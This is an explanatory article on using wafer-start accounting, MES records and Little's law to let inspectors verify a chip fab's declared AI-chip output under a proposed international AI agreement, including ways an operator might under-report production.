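# Wafer-start accounting as a way to verify what a chip fab produces

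## What a wafer account would record, and what it is meant to catch

Wafer-start accounting means keeping a balance of the silicon wafers in a chip factory: how many it held at the beginning of a period, how many it started, shipped and scrapped, and how many it held at the end. Chip makers already record these numbers to run their plants. People who work on the control of artificial intelligence are interested in whether an outside inspector could use the same records to discover that a plant had made more AI chips than its owner admitted. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare an operator's records of uranium and plutonium with what they find in the building.

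### Wafers, dies and fabs

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in advanced plants, on which a manufacturer builds many chips at once. Each chip is called a die before it is cut out and packaged. Machines in a fabrication plant, or fab, build the circuits by repeatedly laying thin films on the wafer, printing patterns into them with light and etching material away. Cutting and packaging come afterwards, often at another company's site. A foundry is a business that runs fabs to make chips that its customers design. For instance, Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes them. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, labelled in nanometres (14 nm, 5 nm). A lower number means denser circuits, which fewer factories can make.

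A wafer start is the release of a blank wafer into the production line. The industry also uses the phrase for a fab's capacity, so published figures can mislead. In the OECD's paper *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, "wafer starts per month" means the largest number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of the type of chip, the size of the dies or how many of them work. An account needs the number of wafers the fab actually released.

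### Why count at the fab

The OECD database lists 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production, and hardly any of them could make a leading AI chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring the hardware behind large AI training runs, Shavit (2023) put the number of plants able to work at 14 nm or below at fewer than two dozen. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. Such counts go out of date as companies build new fabs, and Scher and colleagues point to China's emerging domestic supply chain. Still, a few dozen plants is a manageable number to inspect.

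Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for the data centers that house them, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, and partly because a hidden data center may be difficult to detect. Shavit notes that the plants that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the fabs that make them, so someone would have to be responsible for each wafer, and later each die, at every step. If a wafer went missing, whoever held it last would be responsible. This chain of custody would need a trustworthy initial wafer count, which would come from the fab.

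The draft treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would start monitoring at fabrication and allow a cap on the yearly output of AI chips. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet, so even this proposal does not require a wafer account.

### A declared fab with undeclared output

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes three ways a state could make AI chips covertly: building a secret fab, hiding extra machines inside a declared fab, or declaring the fab and its machines truthfully but under-reporting their output. Wafer accounts address under-reporting. They can't detect a secret fab, which has no declared records to check, and they would expose hidden machines only if those machines used wafers or exits that inspectors were already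 monitoring.

Under-reporting is hard to detect because the same production lines also make permitted chips, such as those for smartphones. Inspectors may find every machine on the declared list and running normally even if the plant is under-reporting.

The account could be false in four ways. The operator could start wafers and never record them. It could record good wafers as scrap and keep them. It could record one product as another, such as a batch of AI chips as phone processors. Or finished wafers could leave the building with no record of a shipment.

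### The balance in its simplest form

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the plants it licenses to draw up a periodic balance of their nuclear material. The NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* defines the inventory difference as the quantity that the books imply minus the quantity that a physical count finds. Written for wafers, the equation is:

opening stock + starts − shipped − scrapped − closing stock = inventory difference

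Stock here means every wafer between release and the exit, including finished wafers that await shipment. The closing stock has to come from a count made independently of the books, because otherwise the equation tests nothing except the operator's arithmetic. A very small fab might produce these figures for a month:

| Entry | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as counted | 100 |
| Plus wafers started | 40 |
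| Minus wafers shipped | 35 |
| Minus wafers scrapped | 2 |
| Minus closing stock, as counted | 101 |

The books imply a closing stock of 103. The inspector finds 101, so the inventory difference is 2. A positive difference means wafers are missing, and a negative one means the fab holds more than its books show. Nuclear plants that process powders and liquids always show some difference, because no one can measure such material perfectly. For a plant that holds only countable items, the NRC expects a difference of zero and regards anything else as a serious problem, because either an item is missing or the bookkeeping is inadequate. The main attraction of wafer accounting is that wafers are countable items.

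A difference of zero does not show that the records are true. If the operator had recorded the two missing wafers as scrap and sent them to a customer, the scrap line would have risen from 2 to 4 and the difference would have fallen to zero. Recording AI wafers as phone wafers changes no figure in the table. Wafers that the operator never recorded don't change the balance either, provided they have left the building by the day of the count. If two of them are still on the line, the inspector finds a surplus and the difference is −2. Of the four kinds of falsehood, only removing a recorded wafer without recording its departure is certain to produce a shortfall.

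An inspector also needs evidence that the operator did not write. Baker suggests measuring production with instruments on the chip-making machines, tracking the fab's purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring its exits. A record of blank wafers delivered, for example, would make it harder to start wafers off the books, since each one needs a blank. Guards at the gate could check what is in the scrap. But these measures, as Baker describes them, track quantities, so an inspector could not use them to tell which design is on a wafer.

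Shavit thinks it may be relatively straightforward to establish how many cutting-edge AI chips the world produces by monitoring production lines. Monitoring could plausibly count wafers, but counting AI chips also requires distinguishing them from other products. Scher and colleagues argue that this is easy, since current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. However, the memory is a separate component that joins the processor during packaging. Of these two features, a wafer leaving a logic fab has only the circuits, so the inspector would have to examine the pattern on the wafer or obtain reliable information about the design.

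### From wafers to chips

A treaty would limit chips, while a fab counts wafers. The conversion takes two steps, and the first is geometry. Lecture slides by Baas, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, give the usual approximation for the number of dies that fit on a wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and A the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. This overstates the number of usable dies, because those that hang over the wafer's round edge are useless. The second term corrects for these partial dies by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

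A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres, equal to 86.8 large dies of 814 square millimetres each. Some of that area is lost to partial dies at the edge. Dividing the wafer's circumference of 942.5 mm by the die's diagonal of 40.3 mm gives a correction of 23.4, which leaves 63.4, or about 63 whole dies. The edge loss is more than a quarter of the wafer's nominal capacity. For a die of 100 square millimetres, the same formula gives 640 dies, and the edge loss is less than a tenth.

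The formula is an estimate. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several versions with exact counts for dies of different sizes and proportions, and supplied adjusted coefficients that bring the estimates close enough to those counts. An inspector with access to the real layout could count the dies instead.

The second step is die yield, the share of dies on a finished wafer that work. In an example on the technical reference site WikiChip, 126 working dies out of 150 make a yield of 84%. Large dies have lower yields than small ones made on the same line, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. A table of 1994 processors in the slides by Baas shows how large the difference can be. A wafer of Intel's small 386DX held 360 dies, of which 71% worked, or roughly 256 chips. A wafer of the much larger Pentium held 40 dies, of which 9% worked,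 or about four chips.

Baas also gives a formula that links yield to defects:

die yield = (1 + D × A/α)^−α

D is the number of defects per square centimetre, A is the die's area in square centimetres, and α, which depends on the complexity of the process, is about 3. For the 814 mm² die, half a defect per square centimetre gives a yield of under 8%, or about five working chips from the 63 candidates on each wafer. A tenth of a defect per square centimetre gives a yield of 49%, or about 31 working chips. An inspector therefore can't work out how many working chips a fab made from the wafer count alone.

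An operator could still hide chips without making a false entry in the wafer account. If each wafer contained 31 working chips and the operator claimed 25, it would hide 6,000 chips on every thousand wafers. Catching this would require following the wafers into testing, where the manufacturer finds out which dies work. The wafer count does set an upper limit on output, since a thousand wafers of this design cannot contain more than about 63,000 chips, however good the yield.

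### A model fab

Actual fabs are far larger than the example in the table, so the figures here describe an invented plant of realistic size, the model fab. It starts 50,000 wafers per 30-day month, in lots of 25. A lot is a group of wafers that moves through the fab together under one identity. The cycle time, from a wafer's start to its finish, is 90 days. The fab scraps 3% of its wafers, with the losses spread evenly along the line. When it makes the 814 mm² die, each wafer holds about 63 candidate dies.

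By these figures, the model fab starts 2,000 lots a month and holds nearly 150,000 unfinished wafers at any moment. An inspector would have to notice a diversion that is small next to these totals. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services could probably locate data centers down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). To fill a site of about that size with undeclared chips, a government would need 323 finished wafers, assuming one die per chip, performance comparable to the H100's and 31 working dies per wafer. That is 13 lots, or about 0.65% of one month's starts at the model fab, which scraps 1,500 wafers in an ordinary month. If the operator booked those 13 lots as scrap and spread them over a year, they would add about 27 wafers to each month's scrap total, and an inspector who took that total on trust would have little reason to ask about them.

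## One lot of 25 wafers, from release to shipment

A month's scrap total is the sum of many entries, one for each time wafers broke or failed a measurement. The totals for starts, shipments and stock also come from entries about particular wafers. A fab keeps these entries in its manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that holds the official record of where each lot is and what has happened to it. An inspector who could read the entries could check much more than one who received only the totals.

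Fab owners rarely publish their MES records, so the best public descriptions come from companies that sell the software. One vendor's data sheet, Critical Manufacturing's *Materials & Containers* (2025), lists the actions its system can record, including receive, hold, release, rework, split, merge, change product, store and ship. Such documents describe what a fab can record, but a particular fab may use only some of these functions, or use other software.

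Lot L200, an invented example at the model fab, shows how the entries add up. Its 25 wafers will carry the 814 mm² die, which in this case is an AI chip.

### Blank wafers become a lot

The fab first receives blank wafers from a silicon supplier and records them in its inventory. The supplier has its own record of the sale, so this is one of the few entries that someone outside the fab can confirm.

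Each blank can also carry an identifying code. SEMI, the trade association that publishes the chip industry's technical standards, has a standard called T7 for a machine-readable code on the back of 300 mm wafers. T7 specifies the code's shape, size and content, including its error-correction data. It doesn't require a particular marking method but is written on the assumption that a laser will make the dots. According to Barcodesoft, which sells software for generating the codes, each one measures 1 mm by 4 mm and holds an eight-character wafer number from the supplier, a two-character supplier code and two check characters. That description follows a 2002 version of T7, which SEMI has since revised. A 12-character line of text may accompany the code, according to *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, an appendix to the manual for an industrial wafer reader.

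An inspector could compare the codes on the wafers the supplier shipped with the codes on the wafers the fab started. A code on the fab's list but not on the supplier's would suggest a second source of blanks. This comparison works only if the operator doesn't tamper with the codes. The check characters catch misreadings, and Barcodesoft's program adds them to any number the user enters. Anyone with a laser marker could therefore put a valid code on an unrecorded blank, or copy the code of a wafer already scrapped.

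Finished chips have the same weakness, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes a proposed remedy. Under a scheme controlled by the chip's designer, the fab would issue a digitally signed certificate for each wafer, stating its lot and process node. Every later manufacturer would sign a certificate that refers back to the fab's. Buyers could then reject chips without a valid chain of certificates. But a government that built chips for its own hidden data center would not need to convince a buyer, and the fab could issue no certificates for those wafers. The industry has not yet agreed on a system for following a chip through its whole life, according to SEMI's chief technology officer in the same article.

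The fab takes 25 blanks from the store, creates lot L200 in the MES and assigns it a product, which determines the sequence of processing steps. Critical Manufacturing's *General Semiconductor Model* recommends making the lot a parent record with one record beneath it for each wafer, so that the lot's quantity is the sum of its wafers. The fab may also enter the number of dies it expects, which for L200 would be 25 × 63, or 1,575. Releasing L200 into the line adds 25 to the month's wafer starts.

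The choice of product matters because an operator might record AI wafers as phone wafers. A lithography machine prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and every product has its own set of masks. Cortez (2024), in *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing*, a guide from the same vendor, expects the MES to tie each product to its mask set, enforce the correct mask at each step and record which one the machine used. To disguise L200, an operator would have to register the AI chip's masks under the phone product or falsify the mask entry for every layer. An inspector could check for the first by examining the masks. The operator could also use the "change product" action partway through the line. That action has legitimate uses and doesn't change the wafer count, so an inspector would need to see every instance of it.

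### Carriers and machines

L200 travels in a front-opening unified pod (FOUP), a sealed carrier with a slot for each of the 25 wafers. The FOUP is identified separately from the lot because it will carry other lots later. Cortez explains that the MES has to record which lot, wafer, carrier and slot go together, and update that record whenever a wafer moves to a different carrier.

SEMI's standard E87 covers the exchange of carriers between a machine and the fab's transport system. When a FOUP arrives at a machine, E87 provides for checks of the carrier's identity and its slot map, which shows which slots hold a wafer. Machines also report when they clamp a carrier and when its door opens or closes, according to *Introduction to the SEMI E87 Standard* by PDF Solutions. The company, which sells software for E87, says all fabs that process 300 mm wafers require the standard.

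A slot map shows that slot 7 holds a wafer, but not which wafer. Reading the code on every wafer at every step would identify them, but Critical Manufacturing recommends the slot map, which it says can be more reliable and cheaper. The fab reads the codes thoroughly when the lot visits a sorter, a machine that moves wafers between carriers and can scan the code on each one. If someone replaced one of L200's wafers with a worthless one between two visits to the sorter, the slot map would still match.

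The checks in E87 also have exceptions, since a fab can't stop whenever a reader fails. Critical Manufacturing's *Container E87 No Carrier Read* lists a setting that lets a machine accept a carrier's identity as verified without reading it when the machine's reader is unavailable. The setting is sensible, but an operator could also use it to run an undeclared lot.

Once the wafers are inside a machine, another SEMI standard applies. E90 requires the machine to provide services for tracking each wafer and its location, while the factory system manages the information, according to SEMI's summary. The machine also reports how its work on each wafer ended. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)*, a proposal to revise E90, quotes the possible results:

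| Result | Meaning in E90 |
|---|---|
| Processed | The machine completed all its work successfully |
| Rejected | The machine finished, but the result may have a problem |
| Aborted or stopped | Processing ended early and the wafer needs special treatment |
| Skipped | An operator or the factory system told the machine not to process the wafer |
| Lost | The wafer broke, or someone or something outside the machine removed it |

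The last of these applies both to a wafer that shattered and to one that someone took away, so an inspector can't confirm from the machine's report that a missing wafer broke. E90 also has no result for a wafer that engineers rescued by hand after a fault. The proposal would add one, and the responsible SEMI committee approved the work in June 2026, with a ballot planned for January 2027.

Machines also log sensor readings such as temperature and pressure, which could help to confirm that a run took place.

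Cortez notes that a single product may need hundreds of processing steps. An ordinary lot therefore leaves hundreds of entries that should agree with each other, and an operator who invented or deleted a lot would have to make all of them consistent. The operator could avoid that work by running a secret lot from a separate computer system, since the main MES would have no record of it. But the machines would still have spent time on the lot, and an inspector might notice unexplained gaps in their schedules.

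### Holds, rework and a broken wafer

Most of what happens to L200 on the line doesn't change its wafer count. On day 12 the lot reaches a difficult printing step, and the fab sends wafer 1 ahead as a test while the other 24 wait. A measurement shows that the pattern on wafer 1 is out of place, so the fab strips off the light-sensitive coating, adjusts the machine and prints the layer again. The second attempt passes, and wafer 1 rejoins the lot on day 14. The MES now contains a split, a rework and a merge, and L200 still has 25 wafers.

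Wafer 1 has passed through the printing machine twice for the same layer. This is a problem for Baker's suggestion of measuring production with instruments on the machines, because the instruments would count passes. To convert passes to wafers, an inspector would have to know how many layers each product has and subtract the rework.

On day 30 a film measures too thick, and the MES places L200 on hold, so it can't move until an engineer releases it. A hold affects the balance only by keeping the lot in stock for longer. The hold record would help an inspector understand why a lot had stood still for weeks.

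On day 40, wafer 13 breaks inside a machine. The machine reports the loss, and someone must then book it in the MES. Under the procedure in Critical Manufacturing's *Record Material Loss/Bonus*, the user selects a reason from those the fab allows at that step, enters a quantity and may add a comment. Lot L200 falls to 24 wafers, and the month's scrap rises by one.

The same software also allows a "bonus", which Critical Manufacturing's *Bonus Reason* defines as an entry that adds back material the plant had written off but then recovered. The vendor's example concerns engine blocks, and a chip fab might restrict bonuses or never use them, but they could distort a wafer account. If the fab replaces wafer 13 with a new blank and records the replacement as a start, the books show 26 starts and one wafer scrapped. If it enters a bonus of one instead, the books show 25 starts and a net scrap of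 zero, although the fab has used 26 blanks. The lot has 25 wafers in both cases. An inspector would therefore want losses and bonuses listed separately, with the wafer codes, because the replacement's code would not be among the 25 that entered the line on day 0.

### Counting through splits and merges

The model fab does not replace wafer 13. On day 55 an engineer takes wafers 20 to 25 out of L200 to try a different process setting. This split is permanent, and the six wafers continue as a separate lot. Under Critical Manufacturing's *Split Material*, the MES creates a child lot and records its name and quantity, the wafers that moved, and their new carrier and slots. Every lot must have a unique name, and Critical Manufacturing's *Material Entity* recommends that a child's name resemble its parent's. The single wafer that went ahead on day 12 was L200-1, so these six become L200-2.

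| Day | Event | L200 | L200-1 | L200-2 | Total in fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release | 25 | – | – | 25 |
| 12 | Wafer 1 goes ahead | 24 | 1 | – | 25 |
| 14 | Wafer 1 rejoins the lot | 25 | – | – | 25 |
| 40 | Wafer 13 breaks | 24 | – | – | 24 |
| 55 | Six wafers split off | 18 | – | 6 | 24 |
| 97 | L200 ships | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| 104 | L200-2 ships | – | – | – | 0 |

Someone who counted lot numbers would find three lots here and estimate 75 wafer starts. Someone who counted carriers on day 60 would find two FOUPs and, assuming both were full, estimate 50 wafers. The fab started 25 wafers and had 24 left on that day.

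A history that links each child lot to its parent shows that L200-1 and L200-2 came from an existing lot, so neither counts as a new start. The links also account for all 25 wafers: 18 shipped under one lot number, six shipped under another, and one broke.

Merges between unrelated lots are harder to follow, because the combined lot has more than one origin. Critical Manufacturing's software lets two lots merge only if they are the same product at the same step and neither is on hold or in transit (*Merge Material*). Other fabs may be less strict. *Multiproduct Lot Merging–Splitting Algorithms for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Bang, Kim and Choi, 2012) describes a fab that makes many types of wafer and can combine lots while their processing is identical, then separate them again. In such a fab, AI wafers and phone wafers might share a lot number for several steps. The wafer codes would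 still distinguish them, so the safest rule for an inspector is to follow individual wafers and treat the lot as a label that can change.

With that rule, the MES can supply every figure on the book side of the balance. Releases give the starts, ship entries give the shipments, and losses minus bonuses give the scrap. The wafers in all open lots are the stock that a physical count should find.

The value of these entries depends on who can change them. Critical Manufacturing's software attaches a named permission to actions such as booking a loss, so a fab can limit which employees perform them. In GE's manufacturing software, the history of an operation shows the action, lot, user and time, according to GE's *Access the History of an Operation*. Parsec's *Audit Trails vs. Operational History in MES* distinguishes the history of how a plant made a product from the audit trail, which shows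 how people created, modified or approved the records. A plant can have the production history without an audit trail of later corrections. In Oracle's software, for example, an administrator has to switch the audit trail on, according to *How You Enable Audit Trail for Manufacturing Work Orders*. The GE and Oracle products are for manufacturing in general, so they don't establish what any chip fab does. Even a complete audit trail would sit on the operator's own computers, under the control of its own administrators. Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD has called for records that nobody can alter and for third-party audits, according to SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), but his aim is to give customers confidence in the chips they buy.

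### Test, storage and shipment

L200 reaches the end of the line on day 90 with 18 wafers. The fab then tests each die electrically with fine probes and maps the ones that work. Lots may divide again at this stage. yieldWerx, which sells software for analysing test data, gives the example of a 25-wafer lot that becomes three test lots of 8, 8 and 9 wafers, each with a new name.

Critical Manufacturing advises plants to switch a lot's main quantity from wafers to dies between probing and the packaging step that removes the dies from the wafer. L200's quantity might then change from 18 wafers to 1,134 dies, or to about 558 if the fab carries forward only the working dies, at the 31 per wafer assumed earlier. An inspector needs both the wafer count and the die count for the lot at the moment of the switch, because otherwise nothing connects the wafer account to the chip account.

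Some chips can still be traced to their wafer after packaging. yieldWerx's *Semiconductor Traceability Using Lot Genealogy For Multi-Chip Modules* describes an electronic chip identifier that contains the lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. If inspectors found such a chip in a data center, they could look up its lot in the fab's records, and if the lot wasn't there, that would be strong evidence of undeclared production. But the manufacturer assigns these identifiers, so it could give an undeclared chip the identifier of a declared one. Inspectors would discover this only if they found both chips, or if the records showed that the declared die had failed its test.

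The tested wafers go into storage and remain part of the fab's stock. On day 97 the fab moves the 18 wafers to a shipping box and records the shipment. The packaging plant records their receipt, and Critical Manufacturing's system can pass the data from one site to the other. If a different company owns the packaging plant, its record is an outside check on the fab's entry, like the silicon supplier's sales record at the beginning. L200-2, which waited for extra measurements, finishes the line on day 98 and ships on day 104.

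### What counts as a start, and what counts as an out

Two honest operators with accurate records of the same events could still report different totals, because "wafer start" has no single agreed meaning. The total depends, for example, on which wafer size is used as the unit. The OECD converts its capacity figures into 200 mm equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so the model fab's 50,000 starts a month would appear as 112,500.

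Fabs also differ in which wafers they count as starts. They run many wafers that never become products, for instance to test a machine before production resumes, and an operator might count these or leave them out. SEMI's statistics on silicon deliveries include unused test wafers, so deliveries of blanks will normally exceed product starts. But Cortez describes test wafers that go back for reuse, recycling or reclaiming, so one blank may enter the line several times. If a fab counts each entry, it can report more starts than it received blanks. Fabs must also decide whether to count a production lot again if they strip the wafers clean and restart them.

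Some products consist of two wafers bonded face to face, so the fab starts two wafers for each stack it finishes. An inspector who expected equal numbers would think half the wafers were missing. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* avoids this problem by measuring the capacity of such fabs in stacked wafers and that of other fabs in wafer starts.

Neither that rule nor the OECD's definition fixes the moment at which a start occurs. One fab might book it on releasing the lot in the MES, and another when the first machine processes the lot. Suppose that the model fab releases its usual 2,000 lots in a month. A machine near the beginning of the line is out of service on the last day, so more lots than usual are waiting when the month ends:

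| | Lots | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Released this month | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Plus released last month, first processed this month | 20 | 500 |
| Minus released this month, still waiting at the end | 60 | 1,500 |
| First processed this month | 1,960 | 49,000 |

The totals differ by 1,000 wafers, about three times the 323 that would fill the hidden data center described earlier. The 60 waiting lots amount to less than one day's releases.

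This kind of difference can also cause a false alarm. If the operator records a wafer as started only when it reaches the first machine, but the inspector counts every released wafer as stock, the month's balance will show a surplus of 1,000 wafers.

A "wafer out" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean a wafer that has reached the end of the line, passed through testing or left the building. If the fab released L200 on the 27th of a 30-day month, 18 of its wafers would reach the end of the line three months later, on the 27th, finish testing on the 30th and ship on the 4th of the following month. A fab that counts outs at the end of the line would report 18 of L200's wafers in the earlier month and six in the later one, while a fab that counts shipments would report all 24 in the later month. If an inspector used the first fab's outs instead of shipments in the balance, the 18 wafers in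 storage would count both as removed and as stock, and the balance for L200 would show a surplus of 18.

Timing differences largely cancel over a year, because a wafer missing from one month's total appears in the next. Differences over which wafers to include accumulate every month. A list of wafer codes, with the date of every release, first processing step, scrap entry, test and shipment, would help an inspector more than a treaty that defined each term. The inspector could then calculate the totals under any convention and check that starts, stock and outs all used the same one.

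## A quarter's balance at a model fab

Suppose the model fab and its inspector have agreed to count starts at release and outs at the end of the line, and to exclude wafers that will never become products from the account. Work in progress (WIP) means all wafers the fab has started but not yet finished or scrapped. The account covers a 90-day quarter, which happens to equal the model fab's cycle time.

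In that quarter the fab starts 150,000 wafers. It has run at the same pace for a long time, so it also finishes 145,500 wafers and scraps 4,500, which is 3% of starts:

| Entry | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening WIP | 147,750 |
| Plus wafers started | 150,000 |
| Minus wafers finished | 145,500 |
| Minus wafers scrapped | 4,500 |
| Minus closing WIP | 147,750 |
| Inventory difference | 0 |

The WIP is the same size at both counts but consists of different wafers. Of the 147,750 wafers on the line at the opening count, the fab finishes 145,500 during the quarter and scraps 2,250. It also scraps 2,250 of the 150,000 wafers it starts that quarter, which leaves 147,750 on the line at the closing count. If the inspector recorded the wafer codes at both counts, any code that appeared twice would belong to a delayed wafer, and the hold records should explain the delay.

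This account stops at the end of the line, and finished wafers may then wait in a store. Suppose the store holds 10,000 wafers at the opening count. During the quarter it receives the 145,500 finished wafers and the fab ships 144,000, so the store holds 11,500 at the end. Counting the line and the store together, the opening stock is 157,750 and the closing stock is 159,250:

157,750 + 150,000 − 144,000 − 4,500 − 159,250 = 0

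The inspector needs this wider version because, if the account stopped at the end of the line, someone could remove 1,500 wafers from the store and the difference would still be zero.

### Where the 147,750 comes from

The size of the WIP follows from how fast wafers flow through the fab and how long they stay. The relation is known as Little's law, after John Little of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published a proof in 1961:

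WIP = flow rate × cycle time

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) uses a chip fab as an example. If the fab starts 1,000 wafers a day and has an average of 45,000 on the line, a wafer must spend 45 days there on average. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third.

The model fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, but scrap reduces the number that finish to 48,500. Since the losses occur evenly along the line, the average flow is 49,250 wafers a month. Multiplying by a cycle time of three months gives 147,750 wafers in process.

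FabTime (2000), a newsletter from a company that sells cycle-time software to fab managers, describes another way to correct for scrap, which is to keep the full start rate and average the time in the fab over all wafers, including scrapped ones. At the model fab, 97% of wafers stay for 90 days and 3% stay for 45 days on average, so the overall average is 88.65 days. At 50,000 starts per 30 days, that again gives 147,750 wafers in the fab. An inspector who ignored scrap would expect 150,000 and think that 2,250 were missing.

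A wafer-day is one wafer on the line for one day. Little's law holds because we can add up a quarter's wafer-days in two ways and get the same total. An average of 147,750 wafers on the line over 90 days gives 147,750 × 90, or about 13.3 million wafer-days. The quarter's 150,000 new wafers, each spending an average of 88.65 days in the fab, give 150,000 × 88.65, which is the same number. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains why the law holds for queues in general.

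In symbols, let A be the total wafer-days, T the length of the period and N the number of wafers. The average WIP is A/T, the flow rate is N/T and the average stay is A/N, so

A/T = (N/T) × (A/N)

The proof requires no assumption about the number of machines or the order in which the fab processes its lots.

There is a complication at the two ends of the period. The new wafers spend some of their 88.65 days on the line after the quarter is over, while older wafers spend days there that the second sum leaves out. These amounts cancel at the model fab only because it is in a steady state. For a factory that never empties, Little and Graves set three conditions for using the law as an approximation:

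- everything that enters must eventually leave;
- the WIP must be roughly the same at the beginning and end of the period;
- the average age of the WIP must not be rising or falling.

Lots on permanent hold would break the last condition. The total number of wafers on the line might stay constant while a growing share of them never moved, and the rest would be moving through the line faster than the law implied.

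Little also proves a version of his law that is exact over any finite period, whether or not the fab is steady. It counts every wafer present at any time in the period, but only the days each wafer spends in the fab during that period. For the model fab's quarter, this gives 297,750 wafers with an average stay of 44.7 days. The WIP is still 147,750, but 44.7 days is not the time it takes to make a wafer. An inspector can predict the WIP from a known cycle time only if the fab is steady.

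### When the fab is not steady

Suppose the model fab installs more machines and raises its starts to 60,000 wafers a month at the beginning of the quarter, with the cycle time unchanged. It starts 180,000 wafers during the quarter, scraps 4,950 and finishes the same 145,500 as before, because those wafers were all started before the increase. The closing WIP is 177,300 wafers, and the inventory difference is still zero.

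If the inspector applies Little's law halfway through that quarter, using the new start rate, the expected WIP is 177,300 wafers. The line holds about 162,600 because it has not yet filled up, so the inspector would wrongly conclude that some 14,700 wafers had disappeared. If the fab had cut its starts to 40,000 instead, the line would hold about 14,700 more wafers than the calculation predicts, which would look like secret production. The balance avoids both errors because it uses actual starts and removals and requires no assumption about how fast wafers move.

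Industry-wide wafer starts rarely hold steady from year to year. According to IC Insights' *Wafer Capacity Forecast to Climb 8.7% As 10 New Fabs Enter Production* (2022), their annual growth ranged from −4.7% in 2019 to 19.0% in 2021. A single fab's starts can change more abruptly.

TSMC's inventory, for example, rose by seven days in one quarter, to 87 days, mainly because the company was increasing production on its new 2 nm process (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Inventory days compare the value of a company's stock with its daily cost of sales, so they can't be converted directly into wafers. If the model fab's WIP rose by the same proportion, it would grow by almost 13,000 wafers.

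A change in the product mix has a similar effect even if the number of starts stays constant. If half of the model fab's wafers take 80 days and half take 100, the average is 90 days. If the slower product grows to 60% of starts, the average rises to 92 days and the WIP eventually rises by about 3,280 wafers. TSMC told investors on the same call that it was converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm wafers and sharing capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes, so an inspector should expect such changes. As Little shows, the law also holds for each class of item separately, so the inspector could calculate the expected WIP for each product, provided the operator labels the products truthfully.

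### Hidden starts

Now suppose the operator of the steady fab secretly starts an extra 500 wafers a month, 1% of the declared number, and sends them down the line with the rest. After three months the line holds about 1,480 more wafers than the books show. If the inspector counts every wafer, the first quarter's balance has a difference of about −1,480, a surplus the operator would have to explain.

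In the next quarter the difference returns to zero. The opening and closing counts both include about 1,480 hidden wafers, because new ones have replaced those that left. The balance detects changes in the stock that the declared flows do not explain, and steady secret production causes no such change. An inspector who missed the first quarter, or who first counted after the cheating began, would see nothing wrong.

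Using Little's law, the inspector can predict the size of the stock from the declared starts, scrap and cycle time. The inspector would expect 147,750 wafers and would find 1,480 more than that in every quarter.

But the prediction's accuracy depends on the estimate of the cycle time. An error of one day changes the expected WIP by about 1,640 wafers, which is more than the surplus. The operator could explain the extra wafers by claiming that the average lot took 90.9 days instead of 90. In general, a 1% error in the cycle time can hide 1% of starts, so if the inspector knew the cycle time only to within a week, nearly 8% of starts could be hidden.

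Checking each wafer's code against the manufacturing execution system would expose the hidden wafers more directly, if the inspector could be sure of seeing every wafer in the fab.

### How long wafers take in real fabs

Published data give a rough range for the cycle time, but not a value accurate to within a day. The longest-running academic effort to compare fabs began at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 1991. According to *Benchmarking foreign electronics technologies*, a report by the program, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation sponsored the work and chip makers from Asia, Europe and the United States cooperated.

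*Benchmarking semiconductor manufacturing* (Leachman and Hodges, 1996) reports on 16 fabs where the researchers had conducted interviews. The fabs had very similar equipment, processes and products, yet important measures of productivity differed by factors of three to five. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that a fab performs like others of its type.

Fabs compare cycle times in two main ways, according to FabTime. One is the X-factor, the actual cycle time divided by the time a wafer would need if it never waited. The other is days per mask layer, the cycle time divided by the number of times the fab prints a pattern through a mask. FabTime notes that both are harder to calculate consistently than they appear.

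In Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7 nm chips were in volume production, Leachman puts the average at 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer and the best fabs at 0.8. The article gives these approximate figures, of which those for 7 nm and 5 nm were forecasts:

| Process | Mask layers | Cycle time in days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 40 |
| 14 nm and 10 nm | 60 | 60 |
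| 7 nm | 80–85 | 80–85 |
| 5 nm | 100 | 100 |

The forecasts were based on the printing methods of the time. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength, can print in one pass some patterns that used to need several. A manager at ASML, which makes the machines, predicted in the article that the technique would save at least a month at 7 nm.

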